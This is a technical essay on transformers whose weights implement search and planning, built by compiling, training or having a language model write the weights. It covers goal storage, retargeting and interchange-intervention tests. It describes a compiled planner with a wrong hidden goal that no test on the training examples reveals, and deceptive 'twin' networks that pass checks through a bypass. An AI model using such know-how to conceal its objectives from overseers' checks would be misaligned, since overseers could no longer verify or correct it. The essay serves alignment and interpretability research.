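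Outside that range, accuracy dropped steeply as the number of variables grew. The networks had seen tokens for all 20 variables in training, so unfamiliar tokens were not the cause. Part of the drop may come from unfinished searches, which counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues consider the result consistent with their theorem that larger formulas require a larger network. But the compiled network solved formulas with 4 to 20 variables using a single set of weights, so the theorem doesn't explain why a network trained on up to 10 variables should fail on somewhat larger formulas. The trained networks had a slightly different architecture, but the more likely explanation is that training found a procedure that depends on the sizes of the training examples, as it did for parity in the ALTA experiments.

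Still, these networks did much better than the parity networks, which saw only inputs and answers. Here the examples spelled out every step, so the networks had to learn only one small decision per pass. Training is therefore more likely to produce a network that writes out its search than one that runs a long search inside its layers, at least when the training text contains such searches.

### An interpreter written into the weights

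In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) describes a more general machine that he and others built at the company Percepta. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that programmers can compile C and C++ code into. The program is part of the input, and the network writes out what each instruction does. To add 3 and 5, it writes a 3, a 5 and then an 8, each followed by a token that records the change in the height of the stack, which is the machine's working memory. Every instruction takes at most five tokens.

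The network is small, with seven layers, 18 attention heads per layer and 36 dimensions. It has no memory it can overwrite, so to read a memory address it has to find the last token that stored a value there. Each stored address $j$ gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a request for address $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The score is

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

which is highest when $j = i$. For address 5, the stored addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. (The post leaves out the minus sign in the key, and without it the highest address would always win.)

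Each key has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane, and the highest-scoring key always lies on the outer boundary of the set. The software keeps track of this boundary and searches it instead of comparing the query with every earlier token, so lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

The most relevant demonstration for planning is a Sudoku solver. Its program can undo a guess by storing a new value at the same address, because later lookups return the latest value. Tzamos reports that the solver got every puzzle in its benchmarks right and solved a famously hard one in under three minutes, or up to about five million tokens at the stated speed. He therefore attributes other models' failures to the length of the search and the computation needed to attend to so many tokens, whereas some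 researchers think language models are bad at Sudoku because they can't take back a digit they have written.

Percepta almost certainly compiled the interpreter into the weights rather than training it, though accounts of this work disagree. Percepta's post mentions machinery for generating the weights by compilation, but also says that "the model learns an interpreter". Percepta describes its code, however, as a way to compile programs "directly into transformer weights". *mlx-transformer-vm*, another developer's partial port of the code, lists the parts of the original, including one that constructs the weights analytically, and none for training. The post discusses training large models with two-dimensional heads as a possible next step.

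An independent project, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, supports this reading. It is a compiled executor, built to check the claims, in which attention heads with the same kind of keys fetch every instruction and read every memory value. It shows that the design works without training, although it can't show how Percepta made its own weights.

### Where the search and the goal are

The two networks differ in what their weights contain. The 3-SAT network's weights contain the rules for assuming, deducing and backtracking, along with the objective of making every clause true. The input formula determines what that objective means in each case. Planning problems fit this arrangement well. A variable can stand for "the traveller is at node 4 after two steps", and most of the clauses describe the links on the map. The goal can be a clause with a single literal, such as "the traveller is at node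 6 after three steps". Replacing that clause changes the goal without changing the search procedure.

Percepta's interpreter receives both the search and the goal as input, as the looped computers do, rather than storing them in its weights. Tzamos suggests that the compiler could also put a particular program into the weights. A programmer could then compile a planner written in C and supply only the goal as input. The resulting network would again have the search in its weights.

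The 3-SAT network also fits the definition from Hubinger and colleagues more closely than the six-node planner does, because it tries an assignment, tests it against an objective and rejects it if it fails. Each forward pass only chooses the next token, so the search exists only in the sequence of passes, and a detector that examines one pass at a time may miss it. The search is still arguably internal, since the weights contain all the rules that the sequence follows and the text serves only as memory.

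### Reading the search without opening the network

A search written in tokens is much easier to detect than one inside the activations. The sequence `1 2 3 4 5 back 6` shows that the network tried node 5, rejected it and stopped at node 6. In the looped ALTA planner, the order of the search exists only in the vectors between passes. A method that finds the search in the 3-SAT network may therefore have relied only on the generated text, not on the network's internals. To test such methods on this network, researchers would have to withhold the text and provide only the weights and activations.

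Even then, the text leaves out some of the computation, because the 3-SAT network writes down each deduction but not the comparison of all the clauses behind it. Later passes can read both the tokens and the vectors that earlier passes computed at each layer. However, a pass can only use vectors from layers below the one it is computing, so a result that first appears in the last layer can reach the next pass only through the token. Other designs don't have this restriction. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) compiled a processor into a pretrained language model and used the model's recurrent layers as memory, so the stored values don't have to appear in the text.

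How easy a search is to read also depends on what each token stands for. Words like "assume" and "backtrack" are clear on their own. The machine in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) instead writes memory addresses and their new values in binary. Percepta's interpreter writes similar low-level steps, and a reader would have to compare millions of them with the program to find out which numbers were guesses and which were goals. Every step is visible in such a record, but a person would need software to make sense of it.

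A written search also doesn't prove that the network searched. On the six-node map, a network that only looks up answers could store a table with a finished trace for every start and goal, including dead ends, and copy the right one. Such a table is impossible for 3-SAT because, according to Pan and colleagues, there are more than $10^{56}$ formulas with just six variables. Their trained networks wrote valid searches for formulas that weren't in the training data.

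## Storing the goal apart from the search

The six-node planner receives its goal in the input. A builder can also compile a goal into the network and still keep it separate from the search.

### A test for separateness

A network's goal is separate from its search if a builder can make the network plan well for a new goal by changing only one named variable or tensor (a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix). On the six-node map, planning well means that all six outputs are next steps on shortest routes to the new goal.

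This test is too easy to pass. A network for one fixed goal could store its six answers in a single matrix. Replacing that matrix would send travellers to a new goal, but the builder would have to work out the new routes first. The test should therefore also require that the builder can make the change knowing only the new goal, not how to reach it.

A matching model that looks up stored answers for all six goals instead of searching also passes the test, so passing shows only that the goal can be replaced. The next section covers how to show that a search uses the goal.

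### Four places for the goal

The first place to store the goal is a token in the input, as in the original planner. To change the goal from node 4 to node 6, the user moves the "G", and no weights change. To change the goal inside the network, an experimenter has to change both copies, `number` and `distance`, before the first round of search reads them, because later rounds use only the results of earlier rounds.

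Ma and Sojoudi avoid this problem in their graph-search network, which is probably the closest published design to a planner with a replaceable goal. The goal is a token in the prompt. The first layer copies it into a separate block of the vector at every position, no later layer changes that block, and the last layer uses it to choose the next move. An experimenter could therefore change the goal at any point before the last layer.

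This applies only to their networks with three or more layers. In the two-layer version, the goal is easy to replace but affects only when the run stops, not which node the network visits next. Suppose the network starts at node 1, the goal is the adjacent node 5, and the network tries lower-numbered nodes first. The two-layer network visits nodes 2, 3 and 4 before reaching node 5, while the three-layer network goes there directly.

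The second place is a constant in the weights. This takes one changed line in the program:

```python
goal = node == 4
```

The network now plans for node 4 whatever the input. By Tracr's rules, changing the 4 to a 6 alters six weights. Two are in the lookup table for the first `number`, and four are in the table for the first `distance`, which has separate dimensions for 0 and 1. All six are in one first-layer matrix, and the search weights don't change.

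The third option is a table of rewards with one number for each node. Changing the goal from node 4 to node 6 means swapping two entries. Tracr would store each reward as a category, so changing each entry alters two weights, and the swap alters four.

Finally, the network can work out the goal from its input. In this version, the input labels each node with a letter, and the goal is the node whose letter appears only once:

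```python
same  = rasp.Select(rasp.tokens, rasp.tokens, rasp.Comparison.EQ)
count = rasp.SelectorWidth(same)
goal  = count == 1
```

For the input `a a a b a a`, `count` is 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5 and the goal is node 4. The input `b b b a b b` gives the same goal, so no particular letter marks the goal. An experimenter can change the goal during a run just by swapping the values of `count` at nodes 4 and 6, because `number` and `distance` both depend on `count`.

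| Where the goal is | How to change it from node 4 to node 6 | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | Move the "G" | 0 |
| Constant | Change one number in the program and recompile, or edit the matrix | 6 |
| Reward table | Exchange two rewards | 4 |
| Computed variable | Overwrite `count` at two nodes during the run | 0 |

Whether a goal is the network's own objective or an instruction depends largely on who can change it. Any user can move the "G", so the original planner follows instructions. The constant and the reward table stay the same for every input, which makes them more like objectives of the network. The computed goal is in between, because it can differ from run to run but the rule "go to the odd one out" is always in the weights. A detector could correctly report either "node 4" for one run or "the odd one out" for all runs. Even the original planner has a fixed rule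 in its weights, "go to the node marked G".

### Rewards and value iteration

With a single goal node, a builder can't express that node 6 is best but node 2 is also worth reaching. Rewards can express this, and value iteration is a standard way to plan with them. It repeatedly estimates how much reward a traveller can collect from each state. *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017) gives the update as

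$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s')\Big]$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ after $k$ rounds, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

On the six-node map, every move succeeds and the reward depends only on the current node. The update then becomes

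$$V_{k+1}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s' \in N(s)} V_k(s')$$

where $N(s)$ contains the node and its neighbours. Suppose that node 2 has a reward of 4, node 6 has a reward of 12, and $\gamma$ is 1/2. If the values start out equal to the rewards, two rounds give:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, starting value | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
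| After round 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Next node | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

At node 3, the traveller can go to node 2 for the small reward or through node 4 to the large one at node 6. Before the first round, only node 2 looks worthwhile. After one round, both neighbours have a value of 6, and after two rounds, node 4 has 9 and node 2 has 7. If the builder sets node 6's reward to 0 and runs the same two rounds, travellers from every node go to node 2.

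Unlike the goal variable, the reward table also specifies whether to approach or avoid a node. In the original planner, a `- 1` in the search determined this for the goal, but here a negative reward is enough to make the planner avoid a node. The table still doesn't contain the whole objective, because the discount is part of the planning steps. With $\gamma = 1/4$ and the same rewards, a traveller at node 3 would go to node 2 instead. A method that found only the reward table couldn't predict this choice.

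Value iteration is awkward in RASP because each node needs the highest value among its own neighbours, which neither `Aggregate` nor the counting method can find. One solution is to fetch the neighbours one at a time and compare them in pairs:

```python
REWARD = {2: 4, 6: 12}
NEAR = {1: [2, 5, 1], 2: [1, 3, 2], 3: [2, 4, 3],
        4: [3, 5, 6], 5: [1, 4, 5], 6: [4, 6, 6]}

reward = rasp.Map(lambda n: REWARD.get(n, 0), node)
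fetch  = [rasp.Select(node, node, lambda k, q, i=i: k == NEAR[q][i])
          for i in range(3)]

value = reward
for _ in range(2):
    best = value
    for f in fetch:
        best = rasp.SequenceMap(max, best, rasp.Aggregate(f, value))
    value = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda r, b: r + b / 2, reward, best)
```

A node with fewer than three neighbours fills the empty places by fetching itself. To output a node instead of a value, the program can pair each final value with its node number and take the maximum of the pairs.

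Real numbers cause the second difficulty. The comparisons above need categorical variables, whose size depends on how many possible values Tracr lists. It lists 3 at the start, 8 after one round, 19 after two and 42 after three, although only 4 distinct values occur after the second round. In that round, each `max` needs 64 hidden units to compare two variables with 8 possible values each. Someone setting the weights by hand could store the values as plain numbers and use a single unit, because $\max(a,b) = a + \sigma(b-a)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

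The categories also limit which goals a builder can set without recompiling. In the network above, the builder can swap rewards of 0, 4 and 12 between nodes but can't assign a reward of 8, because the network has no dimension for it.

Value iteration networks, a trained design that *Memory Augmented Control Networks* builds on, avoid both difficulties. They use max pooling, a standard operation that outputs the largest of several numbers, and add the reward map again in each round.

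### A planner with the wrong goal

With a separate goal, a builder can compile the red-door example from Hubinger and colleagues. Each node has one of four tokens: a dash for nothing, "D" for a blue door, "R" for a red object, or "RD" for a red door. The intended goal is a door, but the program stores a different one:

```python
doors = rasp.Map(lambda t: t in ("D", "RD"), rasp.tokens)
red   = rasp.Map(lambda t: t in ("R", "RD"), rasp.tokens)
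goal  = red
```

Compiling involves no training, so the builder has to decide which inputs count as training examples. Here they are the six inputs with one red door and five dashes. On all of them, this planner gives the same 36 outputs as one with `goal = doors`. The differences appear when the door and the red object are in different places:

| Input | Training example? | Outputs with the intended goal | Outputs with the stored goal |
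|---|---|---|---|
| `-  -  -  RD  -  -` | yes | 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| `-  -  -  -  -  RD` | yes | 5, 3, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5, 3, 4, 6, 4, 6 |
| `-  -  R  D  -  -` | no | 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| `-  -  -  R  -  D` | no | 5, 3, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

In the third row, a traveller at node 1 goes to node 2 instead of node 5, which takes it toward the red object. A test that started only from nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5 would miss the problem in the last row.

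The two planners differ in six weights, three for the token "D" and three for "R". Neither token occurs in the training examples, so these weights have no effect there and no test on those examples could reveal them. A working detection method should report that this network's goal is red things. The builder can then check the answer against the program and repeat the test with the six weights changed.

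### How the search can disappear

If the goal and the map are both constants, the planner's output never changes. With `goal = node == 4`, it is always 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. A table of these six answers, which needs only one feed-forward layer, could replace the whole program and give the same output without any search.

Tracr doesn't simplify the program this far, because the planner has attention between its rounds. A compiler that optimized more aggressively could compute everything in advance.

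Counting the changed weights wouldn't reveal the loss. Changing the goal from node 4 to node 6 alters two answers in the stored table, or four weights, and changing it to node 1 instead alters five answers, or ten weights. The real planner needs six weight changes in either case, and they follow directly from the node numbers of the old and new goals. Changing the table requires knowing the new routes, so the table fails the second condition of the test.

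The search can also disappear gradually. Suppose a builder saves work by having the planner consider only neighbours that are closer to node 4. This works while node 4 is the goal. If someone then changes the goal to node 3, a traveller at node 1 should go to node 2, but the planner considers only node 5. From there the traveller reaches node 4 and gets stuck, because no neighbour is closer to node 4. The goal variable is intact and the planner still uses it, but the rest of the search no longer works for every goal.

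A builder can prevent full simplification by leaving something else variable, such as making the map part of the input. A table for one goal then needs a row for each of the $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ ways to link six nodes. With 20 nodes there are about $10^{57}$ possible maps, far too many to store.

How much a network has to store depends on the problem. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write the weights of game-playing networks that do no search. Nim has a simple winning formula, so its network needed no table of exceptions. In the two chess endgames, the only perfect network was a table with an entry for every position. The more compact endgame networks found an immediate winning move in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of full games. A player that used the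 same position scores and looked two moves ahead (one by each side) beat the written network in every game.

A goal can also be built into a simple rule. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude wrote networks for control tasks such as getting a car up a hill. Every attempt put a ready-made formula into one or a few hidden units and set everything else to zero. A rule based on the car's velocity is enough to get it to the top, even though the rule doesn't include the top's location. To send the car somewhere else, someone would have to find a new rule.

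### Retargeting the search

Storing the goal apart from the search matters for AI safety because researchers could then correct a network directly. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes this under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, find its search process, and set the search's goal to that concept. If this worked, they wouldn't have to rely on training to produce the right inner objective. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

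The red-object planner shows what these steps involve. The search starts from `number` and `distance`, and the six weights described above connect them to the wrong concept. But the compiled network contains no variable for "door", because Tracr leaves out anything the output doesn't depend on. The researcher would have to build the concept from the tokens "D" and "RD". Wentworth expects that in real systems, too, the first step would probably mean expressing the goal in the network's own concepts rather than finding it ready-made.

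The proposal depends on trained networks having a search that accepts different goals. Wentworth argues in a companion post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), that training should favour such a search for two reasons. First, good searches divide problems into smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a network can find both with the same procedure if the destination is a variable. Second, training tends to favour compact solutions, and one general procedure takes less space than many special ones. A commenter disputes the second reason, arguing that training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs.

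Other commenters doubt that the goal would be in one place. Efficient searches rely on heuristics, quick estimates that determine which options to examine first, and these may suit only one goal. One commenter points out that the chess program Stockfish could in principle search for any aim, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its position scores and endgame tables are designed for winning. Another expects that a network might compare ten plans, or a million, but that most of the work would be deciding which plans to generate. Changing how the network chooses among them might then have little effect. The planner that considers only neighbours closer to node 4 has the same problem.

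Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any start and end. The six-node planner likewise uses the same map of links for every goal. Both sides could be right about different networks. A network that has to pursue many goals or subgoals needs a general search, while one that has always had the same goal can do without it.

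An experiment on a trained agent gives some support to the doubts. In *Searching for Goals*, researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. They tried to read the agent's current goal from its internal vectors with linear probes, a kind of simple classifier. The probes were accurate, but probes that saw only the game's raw observations did about as well, so this accuracy is not evidence that the network represents its goal. Changing the vectors along the directions the probes found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

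Changing weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. But each set of weights worked for only one goal, and finding it took another 50 million training steps. The agent therefore fails the test for separateness. The researchers conclude that it has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range planning that someone could redirect. This result is weak evidence about agents that do plan, but it shows that being able to change what a network pursues isn't evidence of a goal variable.

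### What others have built

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a planner that was compiled from a program with a stored goal and then tested by replacing only that goal. There also seems to be no detailed proposal for one, although a small project could easily have escaped notice. Lindner and colleagues' example programs count, sort and check brackets. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses a language from the RASP family to study checking plans rather than finding them.

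Several constructions come close. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) proves that weights exist with which a transformer, using a simplified form of attention, can approximate a form of value iteration that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The transformer estimates the rewards and the effects of actions from a record of earlier moves in its input. This is a much more capable version of the fourth option, since the network works out both the goal and the map.

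*One for All* (2026) constructs a single set of weights that estimates the values of states for whatever task the input describes, but evaluating states is only part of planning. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that runs depth-first search by generating tokens. The search visits the whole graph, so it has no goal to replace.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes a constructed mesa-optimizer, though it doesn't plan. The network's layers gradually improve an internal model for predicting the next item in a sequence. The paper compares it with a trained seven-layer transformer, whose errors fell with longer inputs in almost the same way as those of seven steps of the constructed network. The constructed network's objective is accurate prediction, which is built into the procedure rather than stored as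 a variable that someone could set to a different goal.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write the weights of game-playing networks. The networks share a fixed design with a block that runs 128 times per move, partly to calculate distances across the board. Such a network could therefore run a search much like the six-node planner's on a larger map, with its weights written by a language model instead of the compiler.

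## Testing that the network searches for the stated goal

So far, the only evidence that the six-node planner searches is its program and some hand calculations. The compiled network needs its own tests, and the simplest is to compare its outputs with the program's.

### Every input

RASP programs also run without compiling. Calling `next_node(["-", "-", "-", "G", "-", "-"])` in Python returns [5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4], and the compiled network should return the same six numbers. A builder can compare the outputs for all 36 combinations of goal and node. An ordinary breadth-first search, written separately, helps locate errors. If the network and the program disagree, something went wrong in compiling. If they agree with each other but not with the separate search, the program is wrong.

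The builder can also compare `reached` and `distance` after every round, since the compiler labels their dimensions. This may reveal an error that doesn't change any move.

### Numerical faults

The network only approximates the program, so a builder should also measure how close it comes to a wrong answer. Some attention always leaks to positions that the selector rejects. Tracr's factor of 100 makes the leak negligible, but a much smaller factor would not. Suppose the factor were 2 and the goal were node 1. At node 6, each rejected position would get a share of

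$$\frac{1}{2e^{2} + e + 4} \approx 0.047$$

After the first round, the search has reached nodes 1, 2 and 5. In the second round, node 6 would receive an average of 0.14 from these three, although none of them is its neighbour. That is above the threshold of 1/12, so node 6 would count as reached one round too early.

At the normal factor, every average in the planner is either almost 0 or at least 1/4, and the threshold step rises between 0.073 and 0.083. A `reached` value between 0 and 1 would therefore indicate a fault. Planners that use `SelectorWidth` have smaller margins because they recover each count $w$ from an average of $1/(1+w)$. Counts of 5 and 6 give averages of 0.167 and 0.143, but counts of 99 and 100 give 0.0100 and 0.0099.

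An invalid input with a "G" at both nodes 3 and 5 creates a tie at node 4, which is one step from each. The program averages 3 and 5 and returns 4, which means "stay", while the network puts one half in each of the dimensions for nodes 3 and 5. A builder should confirm that `step` selects exactly one position per node on every valid input. Reading the six output dimensions directly is also safer than using a decoder that picks the largest one, because the decoder would print a node number even for a tie or an empty output.

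Lower-precision arithmetic can cause faults too. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. When all of a node's neighbours count as reached, the two units of the threshold step hold 92.67 and 91.67. These round to 92.5 and 91.5, which still differ by 1. With a slope of 1,000 instead of 100, the values would be 917.67 and 916.67. Both round to 916, so the node would count as unreached.

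### Interchange interventions

Correct outputs do not show which internal values produced them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests hypotheses about those values with interchange interventions. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the hypothesis is that it stores $x + y$ at some location before adding $z$. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the value at that location, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

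In general, the test compares a network $N$ with an algorithm $A$ on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$:

$$N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the network's output on $b$ after the experimenter copies in the values at location $L$ from the network's run on $s$. The right side is the algorithm's output after the same change to its variable $V$. If the equation holds for every variable and every pair of inputs, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to variables spread over many dimensions.

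Copying values is a stricter test than reading them with a probe, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network where this happens. Their main experiment used difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based model that got 88% of them right passed some of the interchange tests for a step-by-step logical procedure, but a simpler network that got 46% right did not.

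The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines as the share of input pairs for which the network matches the algorithm on every variable. A score below 100% may still be informative for a trained network, but for a compiled planner it means that something is wrong with the network or the test.

### Copying the goal and the distances

To copy the goal, the experimenter has to copy both the first `number` and the first `distance` after layer 1. With source goal 3 and base goal 4, the outputs should become 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, with node 1 moving to node 2 instead of node 5.

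Node 1's output alone is not enough to confirm the prediction. If the experimenter copied only `number`, the final distances would be 2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2. Node 1 would still move to node 2, but nodes 2, 5 and 6 would have empty outputs because they would have no neighbour exactly one step closer.

Copying a single node's final distance, after layer 7, tests the last part of the search. Node 5 has distance 1 when the goal is node 4 and distance 2 when the goal is node 3. Copying the 2 into the run with goal 4 leaves node 1 with no neighbour at distance 1, so its output should be empty. Node 5's output should also be empty, because its neighbours have distances 2 and 0. Node 4 is also a neighbour of node 5, but its output should not change because it is the goal.

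The predicted result of another copy is less obvious. Node 1 moves to node 5 for both goal 4 and goal 6, but its distance is 2 for goal 4 and 3 for goal 6. If a builder copies the 3 into the run with goal 4, node 1 should move to a neighbour at distance 2, which is node 2, an answer that neither original run gives. If node 1 still moved to node 5, the network would not be using the distance as the program says. There are only 216 combinations of base goal, source goal and node, so a builder can try them all.

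*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes a limit of such tests, which cover only internal states that the experimenter can assemble from runs on real inputs. Valid inputs never give the planner a distance of 4, so copying internal states between valid runs cannot test the weights for that value.

### Exchanging the goal between two networks

The next check uses planners with the goal compiled into their weights. The builder compiles one with `goal = node == 4` and another with `goal = node == 1`, then compares all their weight matrices. Only one matrix should differ, in six entries. When the builder copies that matrix from the second planner into the first, the first planner's outputs should change from 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 to 1, 1, 2, 5, 1, 4.

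If other matrices differ, the goal may have affected the search itself, as in the planner that considered only neighbours closer to node 4. The compiler may also have ordered the dimensions differently, which is harmless and which the builder can rule out by comparing dimensions by label. Two stored tables of six answers would also pass this check.

### The lookup twin

The lookup twin keeps all 36 answers in a Python dictionary called `TABLE` and uses attention only to find the goal:

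```python
node   = rasp.indices + 1
marked = rasp.Select(rasp.tokens, rasp.tokens, lambda k, q: k == "G")
target = rasp.Aggregate(marked, node)
answer = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda n, g: TABLE[(n, g)], node, target)
```

Every position selects the goal's position, so `target` holds the goal's number everywhere. A feed-forward layer then looks up the answer. By hand calculation, the twin needs two layers and 29 dimensions, while the planner needs nine layers and 79 dimensions. Size alone is weak evidence, since anyone could pad the twin with layers that do nothing.

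The twin and the planner give the same output on every valid input. Copying the whole goal doesn't distinguish them either, because copying `target` from a run with goal 3 gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 in both. The experimenter has to intervene on the steps between the goal and the answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a similar example of a network that answers everything correctly but fails interchange interventions for the algorithm and locations under test.

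The table also includes the network that stores distances instead of calculating them:

| Intervention | Six-node planner | Stored distances | Lookup twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole goal from goal 3 into goal 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Copy node 1's distance from goal 6 into goal 4 | Node 1 moves to 2 | Node 1 moves to 2 | No distance to copy |
| Copy node 2's `reached` after round 1 from goal 3 into goal 6 | Node 1 moves to 2 | No rounds | No rounds |
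| Delete the link 1–5 | All 36 answers fit the new map | Five outputs are empty | No link to delete |

In the third row, the experimenter also has to copy the `number` for round 2, which holds the same information. Node 2 then counts as reached two rounds early and passes the signal to node 1 in the second round. Node 1's distance falls from 3 to 2, and its next move changes from node 5 to node 2. This shows that the network calculates distances by spreading them.

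Deleting the link sets 14 entries to zero, two in each of the three `near` heads and eight in `step`. Seven of the planner's 36 answers then change, and all of them are right for the new map. For example, the route from node 1 to node 4 now runs through nodes 2 and 3. Some of the new routes have four steps, so this check also covers the weights for distance 4. The network with stored distances still has node 1 at distance 2 from node 4, but node 1 no longer has a neighbour at distance 1 from node 4. To update that network, a builder would have to work out the seven new answers and write them into the table.

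A more deceptive twin could contain the whole planner but take its output from the table. All its distances would be correct, but copying them would not change the output. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built image classifiers with this kind of bypass. Their testing method picks interventions on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, and stops when no such interventions are left. The classifiers' output bypassed an internal value that all the candidates relied on. Because the candidates agreed about this value, the method's selection rule gave no basis for testing it. With the largest interventions allowed, 97% of the runs that included internal interventions ended in a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees. When a planner is too large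 to test exhaustively, a builder should therefore add random copies to those chosen to distinguish between known explanations.

### Whether another program would also pass

A network that passes all these checks calculates its moves from the goal by spreading distances over the map, and it does so in the places that the compiler labelled. The labels matter because they fix each variable's location before testing begins. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, an experimenter can match any network to any algorithm by using a sufficiently complicated translation between internal values and variables. With such translations, even language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a sentence-completion task.

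A detection method must find the goal without labels, and in that setting even simple translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found two directions in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control carrying the one in two-digit addition. But removing both lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. One direction only tracked whether a sum required carrying, the other could shift the answer by ten, and the translation had connected them.

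The planner could mislead a method in a similar way. The dimension for the token "G" still marks the goal in every layer, but nothing reads it after layer 1. A method could connect this dimension to `distance` and report a goal variable that the later layers do not use. Erasing the dimension after layer 1 would reveal the mistake, because the outputs would stay the same.

Even with simple translations, several programs can fit one network. In a network with six hidden neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches between two candidate algorithms and the neurons. The planner's checks rule out the lookup twin and the stored distances, but they can't rule out programs that nobody has thought of.

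Some rivals may also be the same program in different words, so it helps to have a rule for when two interpretations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva propose that they are if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they compare many networks built from each program. In each trial, they check whether a network's internal vectors are more similar to those of a variant of itself than to those of a network for the other program, and then do the same from the other side. If the answer is yes $s$ times in $n$ trials, the score is

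$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the programs are indistinguishable, each comparison comes out "yes" about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both close to 1. If every network is closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

The four sorting programs for detecting permutations, which averaged 0.43 on this scale, differ mainly in what they do after sorting. One checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. An interchange test that covered only the sorted list could not distinguish these two programs.

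The most useful comparison for the planner would be with the network that stores distances, because both choose the next step in the same way. A builder could make the variants as Sun and Toneva did, by training with interchange interventions, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes. A score near 0 would mean that the internal vectors alone are enough to distinguish spreading distances from looking them up. No test of the network can settle whether spreading distances counts as search, because that is a question about the program.

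## Asking a language model to write the weights

Most of the networks so far got their weights from a compiler or from a person working out the matrices by hand. Since late 2026, a builder can also describe a task to a language model and ask for the weights. This method, called weight-space programming, produced the written game players and car controllers in the section on goals. The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026), an MIT blog post. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote, repaired and interpreted the weights of other networks without training them.

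### Breakout in one reply

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and scores when the ball hits bricks at the top. Takehi and colleagues used the version in MinAtar, a set of miniature, simplified Atari games. They gave Astra the rules, the source code and a small network with all its weights set to zero. Astra returned all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code or seeing the network play.

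In a review of the evidence for each experiment, Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, lists these average scores over 1,000 games:

| Game | Written by Astra | Trained for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

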